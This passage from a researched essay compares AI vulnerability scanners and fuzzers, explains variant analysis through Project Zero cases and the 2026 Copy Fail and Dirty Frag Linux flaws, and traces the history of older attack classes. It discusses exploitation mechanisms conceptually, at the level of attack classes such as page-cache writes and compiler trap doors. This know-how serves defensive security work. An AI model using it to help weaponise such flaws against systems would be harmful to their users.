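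The overlap between the specific bugs was 25 percent. Groß says this comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, and the way bugs are tracked helps explain why. When developers repair a bug, a second report of it may close automatically without being marked as a duplicate, so it isn't counted. Developers may also repair a bug that Fuzzilli found before Big Sleep has looked at the code. Project Zero therefore tested whether each system could find vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and the overlap was about 60 percent.

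The 60 percent figure is closer to a comparison of capability, and the 25 percent figure to one of coverage in daily use. Groß concludes that on either figure, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the systems, and he advises software makers to run both. If a defender runs only one system and an equally skilled attacker runs the other, the defender misses at least four in ten of the attacker's finds.

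### Three models on the same code

Different AI models can report mostly different issues in the same code, although two models might be expected to overlap more than an AI and a fuzzer, since both models work by reading code. In November 2026 Echo, a software security company, gave three models the same two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, with the same search system around each model. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that they produced 121 distinct possible issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

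The figure of 1 in 121 understates the overlap for the usual contest between one attacker and one defender, though the overlap is still very low. The three models made 143 finds between them, counting shared issues once for each model that found them. On average, a second model had also made about 16 percent of any one model's finds. A defender who ran two of the models would have matched 30 percent of the third model's finds.

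However, the test is seriously limited because Echo ran each model only once on each project, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It didn't measure how much the same model's findings vary between runs, so the differences may come from chance as much as from the models.

Most of the 121 issues are also unconfirmed. Echo automatically tested only 55 findings, all rated High or Critical, and 42 passed. Some of the 42 may be the same bug found by two models, and the projects' maintainers had confirmed none of the 42. False alarms probably lower the overlap, because two models are less likely to make the same mistake than to notice the same real flaw. If half of the 143 finds were false alarms and no two models shared one, the overlap on real flaws would be about 32 percent.

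Echo also could benefit from the result. Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* reports Echo's argument that the main problem in security is now deciding which flaws matter and fixing them. A company in that business gains if customers believe that no single scanner is enough. Echo calls the test a controlled comparison, not a comprehensive benchmark.

Even so, a defender who can afford Mythos should also run GLM-5.3. It found six validated issues in one library that the other two models missed, and its three searches cost about $22 in total, against $303 for Mythos. It is also an open-weight model, the kind attackers can most easily get.

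Other evidence suggests that even a single model finds different things when people organise its work differently. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 45 AI agents searched 15 open-source projects. Some agents coordinated through a shared forum and chose their own targets, while others worked on separately assigned parts. The findings from the two arrangements had "surprisingly little overlap".

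*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes an AI agent that does variant analysis, starting from past bugs. In about a month it found 40 bugs in V8, only three of them duplicates, although V8 is among the most heavily searched programs in the world. Big Sleep works differently, by reviewing new changes to the code.

One project also shows how much a first search can miss. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), the pseudonymous developer of the program-analysis tool radare2, says he had fixed every bug found through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security teams, early in the year. In October Anthropic's scanner sent him 372 more reports, and he saw no false positives. This doesn't measure overlap, because he had already removed everything the first search found. The second search was also later and may have been better or longer. But an attacker with the second scanner would have had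 hundreds of bugs to choose from while he relied on the first.

### Why maintainers see so many duplicates

Reports from the people who receive the bugs, however, suggest that searchers with similar tools do find the same ones. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. Two years earlier, the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week. By April 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, the list also received duplicates, where two people had found the same bug with similar tools, which Tarreau says had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, has also complained about the duplicates.

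Much of this would happen even if any two searchers still found few of the same flaws. Suppose current tools can find 1,000 flaws in the kernel, close to the number of root flaws that OpenAI found in October, and each report concerns one of them at random. Ten reports a month would produce a duplicate about once in two years. Two hundred a month would produce about 20 duplicates a month, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of reports. That is only one report in ten, but the maintainers would see a duplicate on most working days.

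Some flaws must be far easier to find than others. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, was the eleventh person to report one flaw, which would almost never happen if reports were spread evenly over a large pool of flaws. People who use the same popular model on the same popular program, with much the same instructions, will find the easier flaws first.

Duplicate reports therefore come mainly from bugs that are easy to find. A defender who runs a standard search with a current model will probably find what most amateur attackers would find. The low overlaps come from searches that went deeper or took different routes, as a well-funded attacker's search would.

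Counts of duplicates are also hard to interpret. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving security researchers access to its strongest models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in the project's public ledger, or 23 percent, are duplicates. It is unclear whether they repeat Anthropic's own finds or other people's. The article also reports 1,668 duplicates added since September, which is more than its total of 1,654.

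### Estimating what neither side has found

Researchers can also use overlap to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They net 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 500. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of fish in both.

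Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities in V8, and Fuzzilli found 37. The number that both found depends on what the 25 percent is a share of. The most natural reading is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities that either system found. In that case, about 16 were found by both, and the estimated total is 45 × 37 / 16, or 104. The two systems found 66 distinct vulnerabilities, so about 38 would remain undiscovered. If the percentage is a share of one system's finds, the overlap is smaller and more would remain. The table also applies the 60 percent from the dedicated experiments, although these used a different set of vulnerabilities.

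| Overlap as a share of | Estimated remainder at 25% | Estimated remainder at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct finds | 38 | 3 |
| Big Sleep's finds | 80 | 7 |
| Fuzzilli's finds | 112 | 16 |

A range from 3 to 112 is too wide to guide anyone, and even that range assumes that the method works for software. The method requires the set of bugs to stay the same between searches, but V8's developers added code throughout the six months and fixed bugs as soon as they could. A bug fixed after the first search can't be found again in the second, so the overlap looks smaller and the number of remaining bugs looks larger than they are.

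The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a tool has a 75 percent chance of finding each of 40 easy flaws in a program and a 1 percent chance of finding each of 1,000 hard ones. Two such tools would find about 40 flaws each and have about 23 in common. The formula would estimate a total of about 70 flaws, but there are 1,040. The defender would see the high overlap and think the search was nearly over, although both tools had missed about 980 flaws.

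Flaws that neither system can detect are a worse problem, because they appear in neither count. Big Sleep and Fuzzilli both have to produce a test case that makes something visibly go wrong. If a new attack class works without a visible failure, every instance of it in V8 could be missing from both counts, and the estimate would be the same as if there were none.

### From bugs to classes

None of these studies counted attack classes, and overlap between individual bugs is a poor guide to overlap between classes. Suppose a new class works against 200 products, and an attacker and a defender each find ten vulnerable ones at random. On average, only 5 percent of the products one finds will also be found by the other, yet both have come across the class. The more products a class affects, the more likely two searchers are to come across it independently.

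Kettle's search showed that a searcher can come across a class of attack without recognising it as one. A defender who treats ten such finds as separate bugs will fix ten products and leave the other 190 open, while an attacker who understands the mechanism can go on to the rest.

However, a search that has no check for what a class does will miss all 200 products. The overlap between the classes the two sides find may therefore be nearly all or nothing, and depend more on each side's checks than on how long it searches. If both sides use the same model with similar checks, they may also share blind spots. As far as anyone knows, a shared blind spot like this kept servers safe from the HTTP/2 memory attack for about ten years.

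That kind of safety ends when one searcher changes method. A defender who is finding little new can't tell from that whether attackers are also finding nothing, so it makes sense to vary the models, instructions and checks even after one search seems to have stopped producing new results.

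## Project Zero and variant analysis

In variant analysis, defenders start from a known flaw and look for similar ones, which takes a good understanding of the original flaw but no new idea. Much of the public evidence on how well defenders do this comes from Project Zero, the Google team that compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli.

### A team paid to search everyone's software

Google founded Project Zero in July 2014. Some of its employees already spent part of their time looking for flaws in widely used software, and Evans (2014), who announced the team, credited that work with the discovery of bugs like Heartbleed. Evans wanted people to use the web without fear that a criminal or a government would exploit a bug to infect their computers or monitor their communications, as sophisticated attackers were doing with zero-days. Cluley, in *Google's Project Zero*, quotes Google's promise that the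 new researchers would give "100% of their time" to security across the internet, which meant searching other companies' products too.

The team cannot repair another company's software, so it reports the flaw and sets a deadline. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* credits Project Zero with popularising the usual arrangement, in which the maker gets up to 90 days to release a patch before the finder publishes the flaw. The deadline pressures makers who would otherwise leave a reported flaw open. But publication also shows attackers what kind of mistake to look for, so they can search for variants themselves.

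A team that studies many companies' products can use a flaw found in one to look for similar flaws in others. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in the database that Safari provides to websites. According to Google Project Zero, it was very similar to a flaw that developers had fixed in January 2020 in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome. Apple's engineers could have found the Safari flaw by reading about the Chromium one.

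In May 2019 the team began publishing a list of zero-days that defenders had caught attackers using. Stone (2020) wrote the first yearly review of that list, and the team released eight root cause analyses alongside the review. Readers can use these analyses to see how closely one attack resembles another.

### One mistake, five flaws

Google Project Zero describes a series of flaws in JScript, an old JavaScript engine that was still enabled in Internet Explorer on Windows 10. JScript has a garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects that a script no longer uses. To do this safely, the collector must track every variable that might refer to an object, but JScript left some out. A malicious script could put an object in one of these variables, delete every other reference to it and trigger the collector, which then freed memory that the script could still reach.

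Defenders caught the first attack in December 2018. It used a callback, a script function that the engine interrupts its own work to run, and the untracked variable was JavaScript's "this". In September 2019 they caught a second attack, which used the function's list of arguments in the callback for sorting. Microsoft released a patch, but the test case for the flaw still worked. A second patch in November fixed the flaw, along with the same flaw in a callback for converting data to text. By January 2020 attackers were using the sorting callback again, this time with arguments that had their own names. In April 2020 Microsoft patched a fifth flaw of the same type, which it first listed as exploited and a day later as not exploited.

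Google's analysts attributed the first four to a single attacker, who used the same exploitation method each time. A thorough variant analysis in December 2018 might have ended the series.

Variant analysis begins with the root cause. One attacker exploited a sorting callback that mishandles its arguments, but an analyst can find the other flaws only by identifying the underlying mistake, which is that the garbage collector does not track some variables.

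The searcher then turns the cause into a pattern. In JScript, the pattern combines a kind of variable with a callback, a moment when the script's own function runs. The five flaws involve four kinds of variable and four kinds of callback, which makes 16 combinations to check, though some may be impossible. In 2018 the searcher would have had to list the kinds of variable and callback from the engine's code, but neither list would have been long.

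One person can work through the combinations by hand. A code query can automate this by searching a program's structure instead of its text. For example, it could list every place where the script engine runs a script's function while holding a variable that it has not registered with the garbage collector. A query misses any instance that does not fit its exact form. An AI can work from a plain-English description and recognise the mistake in code that looks quite different, but it will also report places where the mistake is harmless.

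Each hit then needs confirming, and the original flaw usually also provides most of the automatic check for this. The searcher puts an object in the suspect variable, deletes the other references, runs the garbage collector and uses the variable. If the program crashes, the hit is confirmed.

The last step is the patch, which Project Zero calls "correct" if it ends all exploitation of the flaw and "comprehensive" if it covers every variant. Microsoft's September patch was not correct, and its November patch was not comprehensive because it did not make the collector track every variable of this sort. Project Zero finds that software makers often block only the path in the example they received, and that researchers often report a bug without checking how the patch works or exploring related attacks.

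### Causes that defenders left half fixed

The JScript flaw exploited in January 2020 was one of six zero-days, out of 24 that year, that closely resembled flaws already public. Another, in a Windows printing component, differed from a flaw attackers had used the year before only in the ID number of the message that triggered it. Microsoft's first patch left the newer flaw exploitable.

For the other four, Project Zero's list does not mark the earlier flaws as exploited, so defenders had a warning before any known attack. In one case, two outside researchers reported related bugs in Chrome's code for protected media on Android in August and September 2019. The first report led to a note that this code needed a closer look. A third related bug, which attackers used, came to light in April 2020.

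Project Zero missed a flaw related to one it had reported. In 2014 one of its researchers found a memory error in FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, in the code that handles pictures inside fonts. FreeType's developers added a check that rejected any picture more than 32,767 pixels high or wide. But the program had already cut the height and width to 16 bits, which can't hold a number above 65,535. It therefore treated a picture with a listed width of 65,537 pixels as 1 pixel wide, so the picture passed the check and got far too little memory. In October 2020 Project Zero discovered attackers using this flaw against Chrome. The fix moved the check a few lines up, so that it tested the original numbers.

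Anyone can compare the old and new code, so these cases are good evidence that software makers leave known causes of bugs only partly fixed. They also suggest that the makers seldom lacked the ability to finish the fix, since the missing repair was small once someone asked the right question.

### How little attackers needed

The review of 2021 also suggests that attackers seldom needed anything new. Of that year's 58 zero-days, 39 were memory corruption, mostly of very common kinds. The only two that Google Project Zero judged novel were part of the same attack, FORCEDENTRY, which reached iPhones through Apple's messaging app without any action by the owner. One of the two was a classic arithmetic error, and its novelty was in the sophistication of the exploit.

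Sometimes researchers and attackers reached the same variant. Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi studied a flaw in the core of Apple's operating systems that attackers had used in 2020, and by December of that year they had found a close variant of it through variant analysis. Apple had fixed the variant in test versions of iOS 14.4 and macOS 11.2, so Wang and Chi presented it at a conference in April 2021. Defenders also caught an attack on the older macOS 10 that used the variant with the same exploitation technique. It is unclear whether these attackers copied the talk or did their own variant analysis.

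The evidence about attackers is weaker than the evidence about patches, because it covers only the attacks that defenders noticed. The 2021 count of 58 was more than double the 2020 count, and Project Zero attributes most of the rise to better detection and more open disclosure. Twenty people and organisations reported such attacks, up from 10. Apple and Google had recently begun to label exploited flaws in their bulletins, and without those labels at least 12 of the 58 would probably have stayed unknown. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) raises the 2021 count to 69 and gives 41 for 2022.

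Attackers may also have had new classes in reserve but no reason to use them. Project Zero expects them to need new kinds of bug, in new places, only once zero-days become hard to develop. Windows offers a small example. Microsoft worked for years to protect Win32k, a part of the Windows core that programs use to draw on the screen. Win32k accounted for eight of the Windows zero-days caught in 2019, about 75 percent, but only two of ten in 2021. The total was about the same in both years because attackers had spread out over seven components. Better detection in 2021 may hide a real decline, but the figures are consistent with attackers moving on to other weak components.

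### Naptime and Big Sleep

Google's researchers began to give this work to AI in a project called Naptime, which equipped a language model with a human researcher's tools, such as a code browser and a debugger. Naptime became Big Sleep, which found the 2024 SQLite flaw by variant analysis. The researchers gave it recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that those changes had left unfixed. This is much easier than searching for any flaw at all, because the changes show roughly what the mistake looks like and where to begin.

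In 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use, and that the fix came before they could. Google is the only source for what the attackers were planning. The flaw was memory corruption, so the case is evidence about defenders' speed with a familiar class of attack, not about their ability to find new ones.

Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities in V8 in 2026 by reading new code, a broader task than looking for variants of one bug. Groß adds that some of its early reports concerned faulty settings with little effect on security, and that Google has not yet made the system economical enough for a fair comparison of cost per bug.

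### Copy Fail

A series of Linux flaws in spring 2026 shows how variant analysis works when AI is available to everybody. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, in the page cache, and programs read that copy instead of the disk. An ordinary user may read the cached copy of a system program but must not change it, because altering a program that runs with root privileges could let them take over the machine. The file on disk would remain intact, so checking it would not reveal the attack.

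*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the first flaw to changes that developers made years apart. In 2011 they added a decryption routine that used its caller's memory as scratch space, and after a conversion in 2015 it wrote four bytes past the end of its proper output. Also in 2015, they let ordinary programs pass cached file pages to the kernel's encryption code without copying them. In 2017, to save work, they made that code decrypt "in place", using the same memory for input and output. The four extra bytes could now land in the cached copy of a file, and the user could choose their position and value. Each change was reasonable on its own, and nobody connected them for nearly a decade.

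Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, noticed that ordinary users could feed cached file pages into the encryption code, and suspected that few people had looked for flaws there. Lee then used the company's AI tool, Xint Code, to examine the whole encryption subsystem. Lee gave it the observation about file pages and asked it to examine every path that an ordinary program can reach, without naming a particular mistake to look for. After about an hour, the most severe flaw it had found was Copy Fail. This account comes from Theori, which makes the tool, but the company gives Lee much of the credit.

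Kim (2026) puts Copy Fail in the same class as Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw from 2022 that also let users write into cached files. The coding mistakes differ, so Copy Fail is not strictly a variant of Dirty Pipe. But Copy Fail was already five years old when Dirty Pipe became public, and anyone who had then searched for other ways to write into cached files could have found it. It stayed in Linux for another four years, which shows that knowing about a class of flaws doesn't protect anyone until someone searches for the rest of them.

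### Dirty Frag

In *Dirty Frag*, independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim calls Copy Fail "the motivation for starting this research". That research led to two more ways of writing into cached files. The dates below come from the accounts of the people who found and published the flaws.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports Copy Fail to the Linux security team |
| 1 April | The fix enters the main Linux code |
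| 29 April | Theori publishes Copy Fail; Kim reports the first Dirty Frag flaw and posts a patch in public |
| 30 April | Kim reports the second flaw and posts a patch; nine hours after the report, Kuan-Ting Chen reports the same flaw |
| 7 May | A fix for the second flaw enters the networking developers' code; Kim tells Linux distributors under a five-day embargo; an outsider publishes an exploit; Kim publishes everything |
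| 8 and 10 May | The two fixes enter the main Linux code |
| 13 May | The V12 team publishes Fragnesia, a related flaw |
| 22 May | Kim announces a patch for four further public variants |

Kim's first report came on the day Theori published, but the work may have begun earlier, since Copy Fail's fix had been in the public code for four weeks. The second flaw was in the Linux code for IPsec, a set of protocols for encrypted connections between networks, and it produced the same four-byte write as Copy Fail. Theori's patch had stopped one module from passing file pages to the faulty routine, but the routine still wrote past the end of its output, and the IPsec code could also reach it. Users who had switched off the first module to protect themselves were therefore still vulnerable.

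The first flaw was in the code for RxRPC, a protocol used mainly by a network file system, where a different routine also decrypted in place. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, sometimes refuses a permission that the IPsec flaw needs, but it loads the RxRPC module by default. Most distributions do not include that module. With both flaws, an attacker could get root access on most distributions.

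Chen's report shows that two people had the second flaw within a day, but this isn't a clean case of rediscovery, because Kim's patch was already public when Chen reported it. The exploit of 7 May isn't a clean case either. The Decoder reported that third parties had discovered the same class independently, but SiCk (2026), the pseudonymous researcher who published the exploit, describes building it from the public fix in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*. SiCk read the fix after another expert, Brad Spengler, pointed out that it resembled Copy Fail, and had no contact with the people under the embargo. The fix revealed the flaw before any distributor had a patch.

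### A repair that opened the next hole

The first fix for the IPsec flaw marked memory that came from shared pages and made the code copy any marked memory before decrypting it. The code still decrypted unmarked memory in place. A week later V12, a team that uses AI agents to find flaws, announced Fragnesia, a flaw in the same part of Linux. James (2026) relayed the announcement in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* before the patch had reached any stable version.

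Kim traced the new vulnerability to the fix for the old one, in an analysis that Solar Designer (2026) forwarded to the same mailing list in *Re*. The attack route became usable only with the 5 May fix, about nine days earlier. The first patch that V12 proposed for Fragnesia missed other routes. On 22 May, Kim (2026) reported in *Linux kernel* a patch for four more variants that people had published since. Kim expected more variants for as long as the IPsec code decrypts in place, and advised users to keep the affected modules disabled.

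The Copy Fail patch removed in-place decryption from its module altogether because the developers saw no benefit in it there. In the IPsec code, however, in-place processing makes handling traffic faster. Fixing the cause of a bug can therefore slow the code, which gives developers a reason to prefer a narrow repair even when they understand the broader one.

Many people joined the search. In *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, Rice (2026) counts at least five related flaws within a month and more than 300 public collections of exploit code for Copy Fail alone. Over 85 percent of the exploits that Rice's company reviewed were copies of the original or AI rewrites that added little more than coloured text. But at least one exploit advertised as targeting Fragnesia used a new zero-day.

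According to The Decoder, Iranian attackers were using Copy Fail to hijack servers within days, and Microsoft confirmed attacks with Dirty Frag within 24 hours. In both cases, the attackers used flaws that somebody else had published. There is no public sign that an attacker found an unpublished variant first, but working exploits were available before the patches, so attackers had little need to look for one.

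Defenders had a chance to find the two Dirty Frag flaws before Copy Fail was published. Theori reported Copy Fail 37 days before publishing it, and the fix was not yet in the main Linux code for the first nine of those days. The AI scan took about an hour and covered only the encryption subsystem. If Theori or the Linux developers had run the same search on the networking code in those weeks, they might have found both Dirty Frag flaws and released all the fixes together. This is easy to see in hindsight, and waiting longer to publish would have carried its own risk, but the search would have taken little effort.

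### How broadly to describe the mistake

The flaws a variant search finds depend on how broadly the searcher describes the root cause. The description "this module lets file pages into its output" fits only Copy Fail. "The kernel decrypts data in place in memory that may belong to a file" also covers Dirty Frag and its relatives in the IPsec code. In PinTheft, the fifth flaw on Rice's list, a networking module makes the kernel lose track of who owns a piece of memory, and the attacker later writes to it through an outdated reference. Covering all five flaws takes a still broader description, such as "the kernel writes to memory that it does not own."

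Each broader description also matches more safe code, since a kernel writes to memory all the time. The broadest is a rule about outcomes, such as "no ordinary user may become root", which is what OpenAI's search of the kernel tested. Variant analysis and the search for new classes are therefore two ends of one scale. AI makes the broader descriptions practical because it can read thousands of places that fit loosely and discard most of them. Theori's instructions were already fairly far along the scale, since they pointed to a suspicious feature rather than a known bug.

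This record is a strong precedent for the defenders' argument when someone has already found one flaw in a class. That flaw gives defenders a pattern to search for, most of what they need to write a check, and often a single fix that covers many instances. The failures in JScript and FreeType happened because defenders stopped early, and AI makes it easier to continue. Defenders can also search for variants before they publish the first flaw, while attackers have nothing to copy.

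Variant analysis is much weaker for a class with no known member, such as SQL injection before the first one was found, because there is no flaw to start from. Some attacks that seem new do have a publicly known relative, though. A variant search could have found the HTTP/2 memory attack if someone had described the earlier header attacks broadly enough, as cases where a server uses far more memory than the amount of data it receives.

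Better variant analysis could lead more attackers to look for new classes of attack. They have little reason to do so while changing a line of code or a message number is enough for a working exploit. If defenders use AI to fix known causes properly, attackers with enough resources will have to search for unknown ones. The reviews of past zero-days are weak evidence of how well they would do, because attackers seldom had to try.

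## Who reached earlier new classes first

Older classes of attack are better evidence than recent zero-days of who finds a new class first, because governments and companies that kept some of them secret for decades have since released documents or described what happened. For five older classes, the table gives the earliest known finder, the first open publication, any secret use before then, and how long defenders took to stop attacks of that kind from working.

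| Class | First known finder | Open publication | Secret use before publication | Time to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | A study for the US Air Force, 1972 | 1972, but widely read explanation only in 1996 | None known | Still open |
| Subverted compiler | Two US Air Force officers, 1974 | 1974, but widely known only from 1984 | None known | Defence exists, but attacks worked in 2009 and 2015 |
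| Electromagnetic eavesdropping | Bell engineers, 1943 | 1985 | Probably, by the Soviet Union | Never fully closed |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | Unknown | Closed in one cipher from the start |
| Signatures forged with MD5 collisions | Academic cryptographers, 2004 to 2007 | 2007 | None known | Still open in Windows in 2012 |

In all five cases the first known finder was trying to protect systems or doing open research. Only IBM had a fix running before anyone is known to have attacked.

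The cases could support three lessons: open researchers publish a class of attack years before attackers use it, secret agencies know of a class long before the public does, or people find a class early and never manage to close it. Each fits some cases, and several cases fit more than one.

### Years of warning

A buffer overflow happens when a program copies data into memory without checking that it fits. *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes a 1972 Air Force study that describes an operating system that failed to check the addresses it copied between. A user could plant instructions inside the system and "seize control of the machine".

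Sixteen years passed before the first famous attack, the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in November 1988 partly by overflowing a buffer. Few attackers followed at first. *A Comparative Analysis of Methods of Defense against Buffer Overflow Attacks* explains that people fixed the known flaws, and that attackers knew little about the method and thought it difficult. In 1996 Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, clearly explained how to build such an attack, even without the target's source code. Attackers then found many new vulnerabilities. In the subtitle of *Buffer Overflows*, Cowan, Wagle and colleagues call buffer overflows the "vulnerability of the decade."

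Shostack + Friends Blog credits the same article with getting defences built into compilers and operating systems, and describes the quiet years before it as a harm caused by secrecy. The article plausibly helped both attackers and defenders, but attackers could use it at once, while compiler makers had to build protections and wait for people to install them.

At least one system had largely solved the problem of buffer overflows by the early 1970s. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, found essentially none in the published security history of Multics, an operating system designed for security from 1965 onwards. Its programmers used PL/I, a language in which every piece of text has a declared maximum length and the compiled program cuts off anything longer. The hardware prevented data from running as instructions, and an overflow ran into unused memory instead of the address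 that determines where the program goes next. Most later systems used C, which leaves length checks to the programmer, and many did not use the hardware protection until about 2002. Memory corruption still accounted for most of the zero-days that defenders caught in 2021.

### The compiler that copies its own back door

The Air Force also sponsored the first known description of an attack through a compiler. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, considered how an attacker could hide a trap door, or secret entry point, in a program's machine code. One remedy is to recompile the whole system from clean source code, but they pointed out that the compiler itself could add the trap door each time. It could also recognise when it was compiling a new copy of itself and make that copy do the same.

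As a test, Paul Karger and Roger Schell planted a harmless trap door in the Multics development system, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, shipped it to the Pentagon. Although their report hinted at the trap door, nobody found it until roughly a year after publication, when an odd error message appeared during an audit at General Motors.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built the compiler version. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) dates his code to June 1975 at the latest and puts its length at 99 lines plus a 20-line script. When the altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled its own clean source code, it added both the password code and the code that reinserted it, so nobody reading the source would find anything. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler without knowing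 what was in it. The group noticed that the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, and eventually got rid of the back door. Thompson described the trick in a 1983 lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984).

Criminals and pranksters took much longer. A 1990s virus infected Pascal source files, according to Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky. Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (August 2009) reported a virus that altered a file used by the Delphi programming tools, so that every program compiled on the machine carried the virus. It had spread unnoticed for several months, largely because it did no damage.

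The most serious case came in September 2015. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* describes how somebody added malicious code to copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, and uploaded them to a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers who used these copies unknowingly built infected apps. The company's follow-up, *Malware XcodeGhost Infects 39 iOS Apps, Including WeChat*, estimates that hundreds of millions of users were affected.

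These attacks were cruder than Thompson's, since the attackers tampered with files around the compiler and didn't need it to recognise itself. Developers can detect Thompson's version by compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler and checking whether the result behaves the same as the original. That wouldn't have helped people who downloaded Xcode from an unofficial site and never checked the download. Induc appeared 35 years after this kind of attack was first described, but most developers never adopted a routine that would have caught either attack.

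### What IBM knew in 1974

The clearest case of people secretly knowing about an attack before the public did involves the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. IBM's designers knew a powerful method of breaking ciphers that academics first published in 1990. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, tells the story in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* and admits to strong opinions about it.

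DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the message with bits of the secret key, then replaces small groups of bits using eight fixed tables called S-boxes. An analyst who doesn't know the key can't follow a single message through the rounds. Differential cryptanalysis instead follows the difference between two messages. DES combines both with the same key bits, so the key cancels out of the difference.

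For a given input difference, an S-box produces some output differences more often than others. For one input difference in the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference, compared with 2 if all 16 output differences were equally common. An analyst can therefore predict how a difference will probably travel through the rounds, have a very large number of chosen pairs encrypted, and learn bits of the key from a pair that ends with the predicted difference.

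IBM's team required that no S-box produce the same output difference for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each S-box that a difference passes through multiplies the probability of the prediction by at most a quarter. They also arranged the cipher so that differences pass through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, or about 25 over 16 rounds. If the S-boxes behave independently, this brings the probability down to about one in 10^15. Academics later found ways to skip some of the rounds, but their best attack still needed a machine that held the key to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. Coppersmith calls this infeasible.

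IBM kept the reasons for its design secret after talks with the NSA, the US agency responsible for signals intelligence. Publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The tables in the design strengthened the cipher, but because they were unexplained, outsiders suspected a deliberate weakness.

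DES protected its users against the attack from 1977, 13 years before the method became public. Designers elsewhere had no such warning, and in 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher published by the Japanese telephone company NTT. Sean Murphy published the full method in 1990, using it against a stronger version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir developed the method independently and, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used it to break an eight-round version of DES within minutes on a PC.

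IBM was a defender of DES, but an agency that kept differential cryptanalysis secret for its own advantage was a potential attacker of everyone else's ciphers. The NSA has not said that it used the technique to read foreign messages before 1990. A list of known attack classes compiled from public sources in 1985 would have omitted differential cryptanalysis.

### A discovery that defenders forgot

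Electronic machines give off faint radio signals, and a listener with the right equipment can sometimes use them to recover the information inside. In 1985, a paper by the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck made the public aware that computer screens were vulnerable. American defenders had known about the general problem since 1943, though they had lost track of it once.

NSA's internal account, *TEMPEST*, describes a discovery made at Bell during the Second World War. A researcher was testing a machine that the US military used to encrypt teleprinter messages. An oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory jumped each time the machine took a step, and the researcher found that the jumps revealed the original message. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, gives the account's author as Jeffrey Friedman and its date as summer 1972. The agency declassified it on 29 April 2008, according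 to Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST*.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered in the field, so Bell's engineers set up across the street from one of its cipher centres in New York, about 80 feet away. They recorded for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about three quarters of the text. Bell developed countermeasures in roughly six months, such as shielding the machine and filtering its power lines. But the modified machine had trouble getting rid of heat and was hard to maintain, and every machine in use would have had to come back from the field. The Signal Corps rejected the modifications and told commanders to guard a zone about 100 feet across.

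When the war ended, most of the people involved left, and the files were scattered or destroyed. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem in the same model of machine and read messages from a quarter of a mile down the signal line. NSA then tested every other cipher machine and found that all of them gave off signals.

The evidence of Soviet use is circumstantial but hard to dismiss. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters produced much less of it. In 1964 Americans discovered more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, along with a metal grid in the ceiling above the communications area. NSA had found that it could recover what a cipher machine was processing from sounds picked up by ordinary microphones.

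NSA admits that its people found new leaks faster than they could stop them, and suggests that "the attack is more exciting than the defense". It based its rule of guarding 200 feet in every direction on what most stations could manage, and had no evidence that interception failed beyond that distance. Bell discovered the problem and had a fix in the 1940s, but the United States went years without protection because the fix was inconvenient.

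### Flame and the fingerprint that two files shared

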